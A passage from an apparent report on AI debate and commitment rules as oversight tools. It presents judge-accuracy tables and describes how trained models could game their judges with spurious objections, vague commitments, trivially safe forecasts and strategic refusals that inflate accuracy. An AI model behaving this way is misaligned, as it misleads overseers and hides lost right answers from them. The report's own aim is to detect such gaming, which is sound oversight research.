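| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
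| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title overstates these results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly without a supplied belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly with one. Smaller models did worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The prompts that supplied beliefs also included an instruction for the judge to revise them if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions.

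Debaters defended assigned statements throughout, so the study compares judges rather than commitment rules. But if the same debates can help one judge and mislead another, the same commitment rule might too. An overseer should therefore test the rule with the kind of judge that will be used in practice. If people will judge, model judges can help discard bad versions of the rule, but the final trial should include people. Recruiting them is expensive. The study recruited about 690 people to keep 507, and at that rate, collecting 2,500 verdicts from people who each judge one debate would require recruiting about 3,400.

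Jiang and colleagues tested a different kind of gap between judge and experts in their July 2026 work on disagreement resolution. The judge had the same information as the two expert models but was much worse at using it. On its own, it answered only 19.6% of the 620 disputed questions correctly. The table adds a third condition to the two results reported earlier.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
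|---|---|
| A debate in which neither expert could change its answer | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from two experts who never read each other's | 57.0% |
| A joint discussion in which either expert could adopt the other's answer | 62.1% |

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that debate may have helped people in the October study because it supplied facts they lacked. A judge who has the facts but can't follow the reasoning may gain less from hearing two fixed positions. The studies also used different judges, debaters and questions, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

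The 62.1% is also a poor measure of the judge, who adopted the experts' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. An overseer who always took the stronger expert's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time on average. With a more capable judge, the advantage of joint discussion disappeared.

A trial would need four arms to separate the effect of the experts' shared goal from the effect of their freedom to concede. Experts would try to win in two arms and to find the truth in the other two, and they would be allowed to concede in only one arm of each pair.

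### When the model is trained against the rule

All the trials in the last section used prompted models, which don't learn from the judge's verdicts. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so over thousands of verdicts a model can find ways around a rule that a prompted model would follow.

In Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, models that were prompted to behave badly but rewarded for convincing the judge still became more accurate, so the reward outweighed the prompt. Reward could also undermine a commitment rule, because models may stop following an instruction to be specific if vague commitments earn more reward. Models learned to exploit a weaker judge's errors sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for this.

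Tracking only the model's accuracy can miss the problem. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the answers kept improving while the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. The overseer should repeat the trial at intervals during training, on questions held out of training, and measure both error rates each time. A second judge, whose verdicts are never used as rewards, should assess the same answers. If only the training judge accepts more of them over time, the model is probably learning what persuades that judge.

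The commitments themselves can also give early warning.

| Sign | What to measure | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer commitments | How often two readers disagree about whether an outcome keeps the commitment, and how many outcomes would keep it | Tasks have become more open-ended |
| Safer predictions | The Brier score, compared with the score from always forecasting the usual rate for that kind of event | The agent now chooses more reliable methods |
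| More amendments | The share of plans that the agent changes, especially after seeing results | Tasks have become less familiar |
| Refusals to commit | The share of all cases in which the agent makes no commitment | The agent has become more honest about what it doesn't know |

An agent can improve its forecasting score without improving oversight by predicting events that are almost certain. An honest 70% forecast of a clean restart has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, as calculated earlier. If the agent predicts with 99% confidence that the server will still have a power supply, its expected penalty drops to about 0.01, but the overseer learns nothing. To prevent this, the overseer should choose which events the agent forecasts.

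Refusals can distort the results in the same way. Suppose an agent used to commit to an answer in all 1,000 cases and was right in 700. After training, it commits only in the 600 easiest and is right in 540. Its accuracy on the answers it gives has risen from 70% to 90%, but the overseer has 160 fewer right answers. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on questions for which each had produced a valid result, which is sensible when results are missing because of technical failures. Refusals should stay in the total, because filtering them out this way would remove the hardest cases from both arms and hide the loss of right answers.

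To test whether refusals are honest, the overseer can ask a copy of the model to answer the refused cases without committing in advance. If most of those answers are wrong, the refusals were useful warnings. If the copy does as well on them as the agent did on the cases the agent accepted, the agent is probably avoiding the rule.
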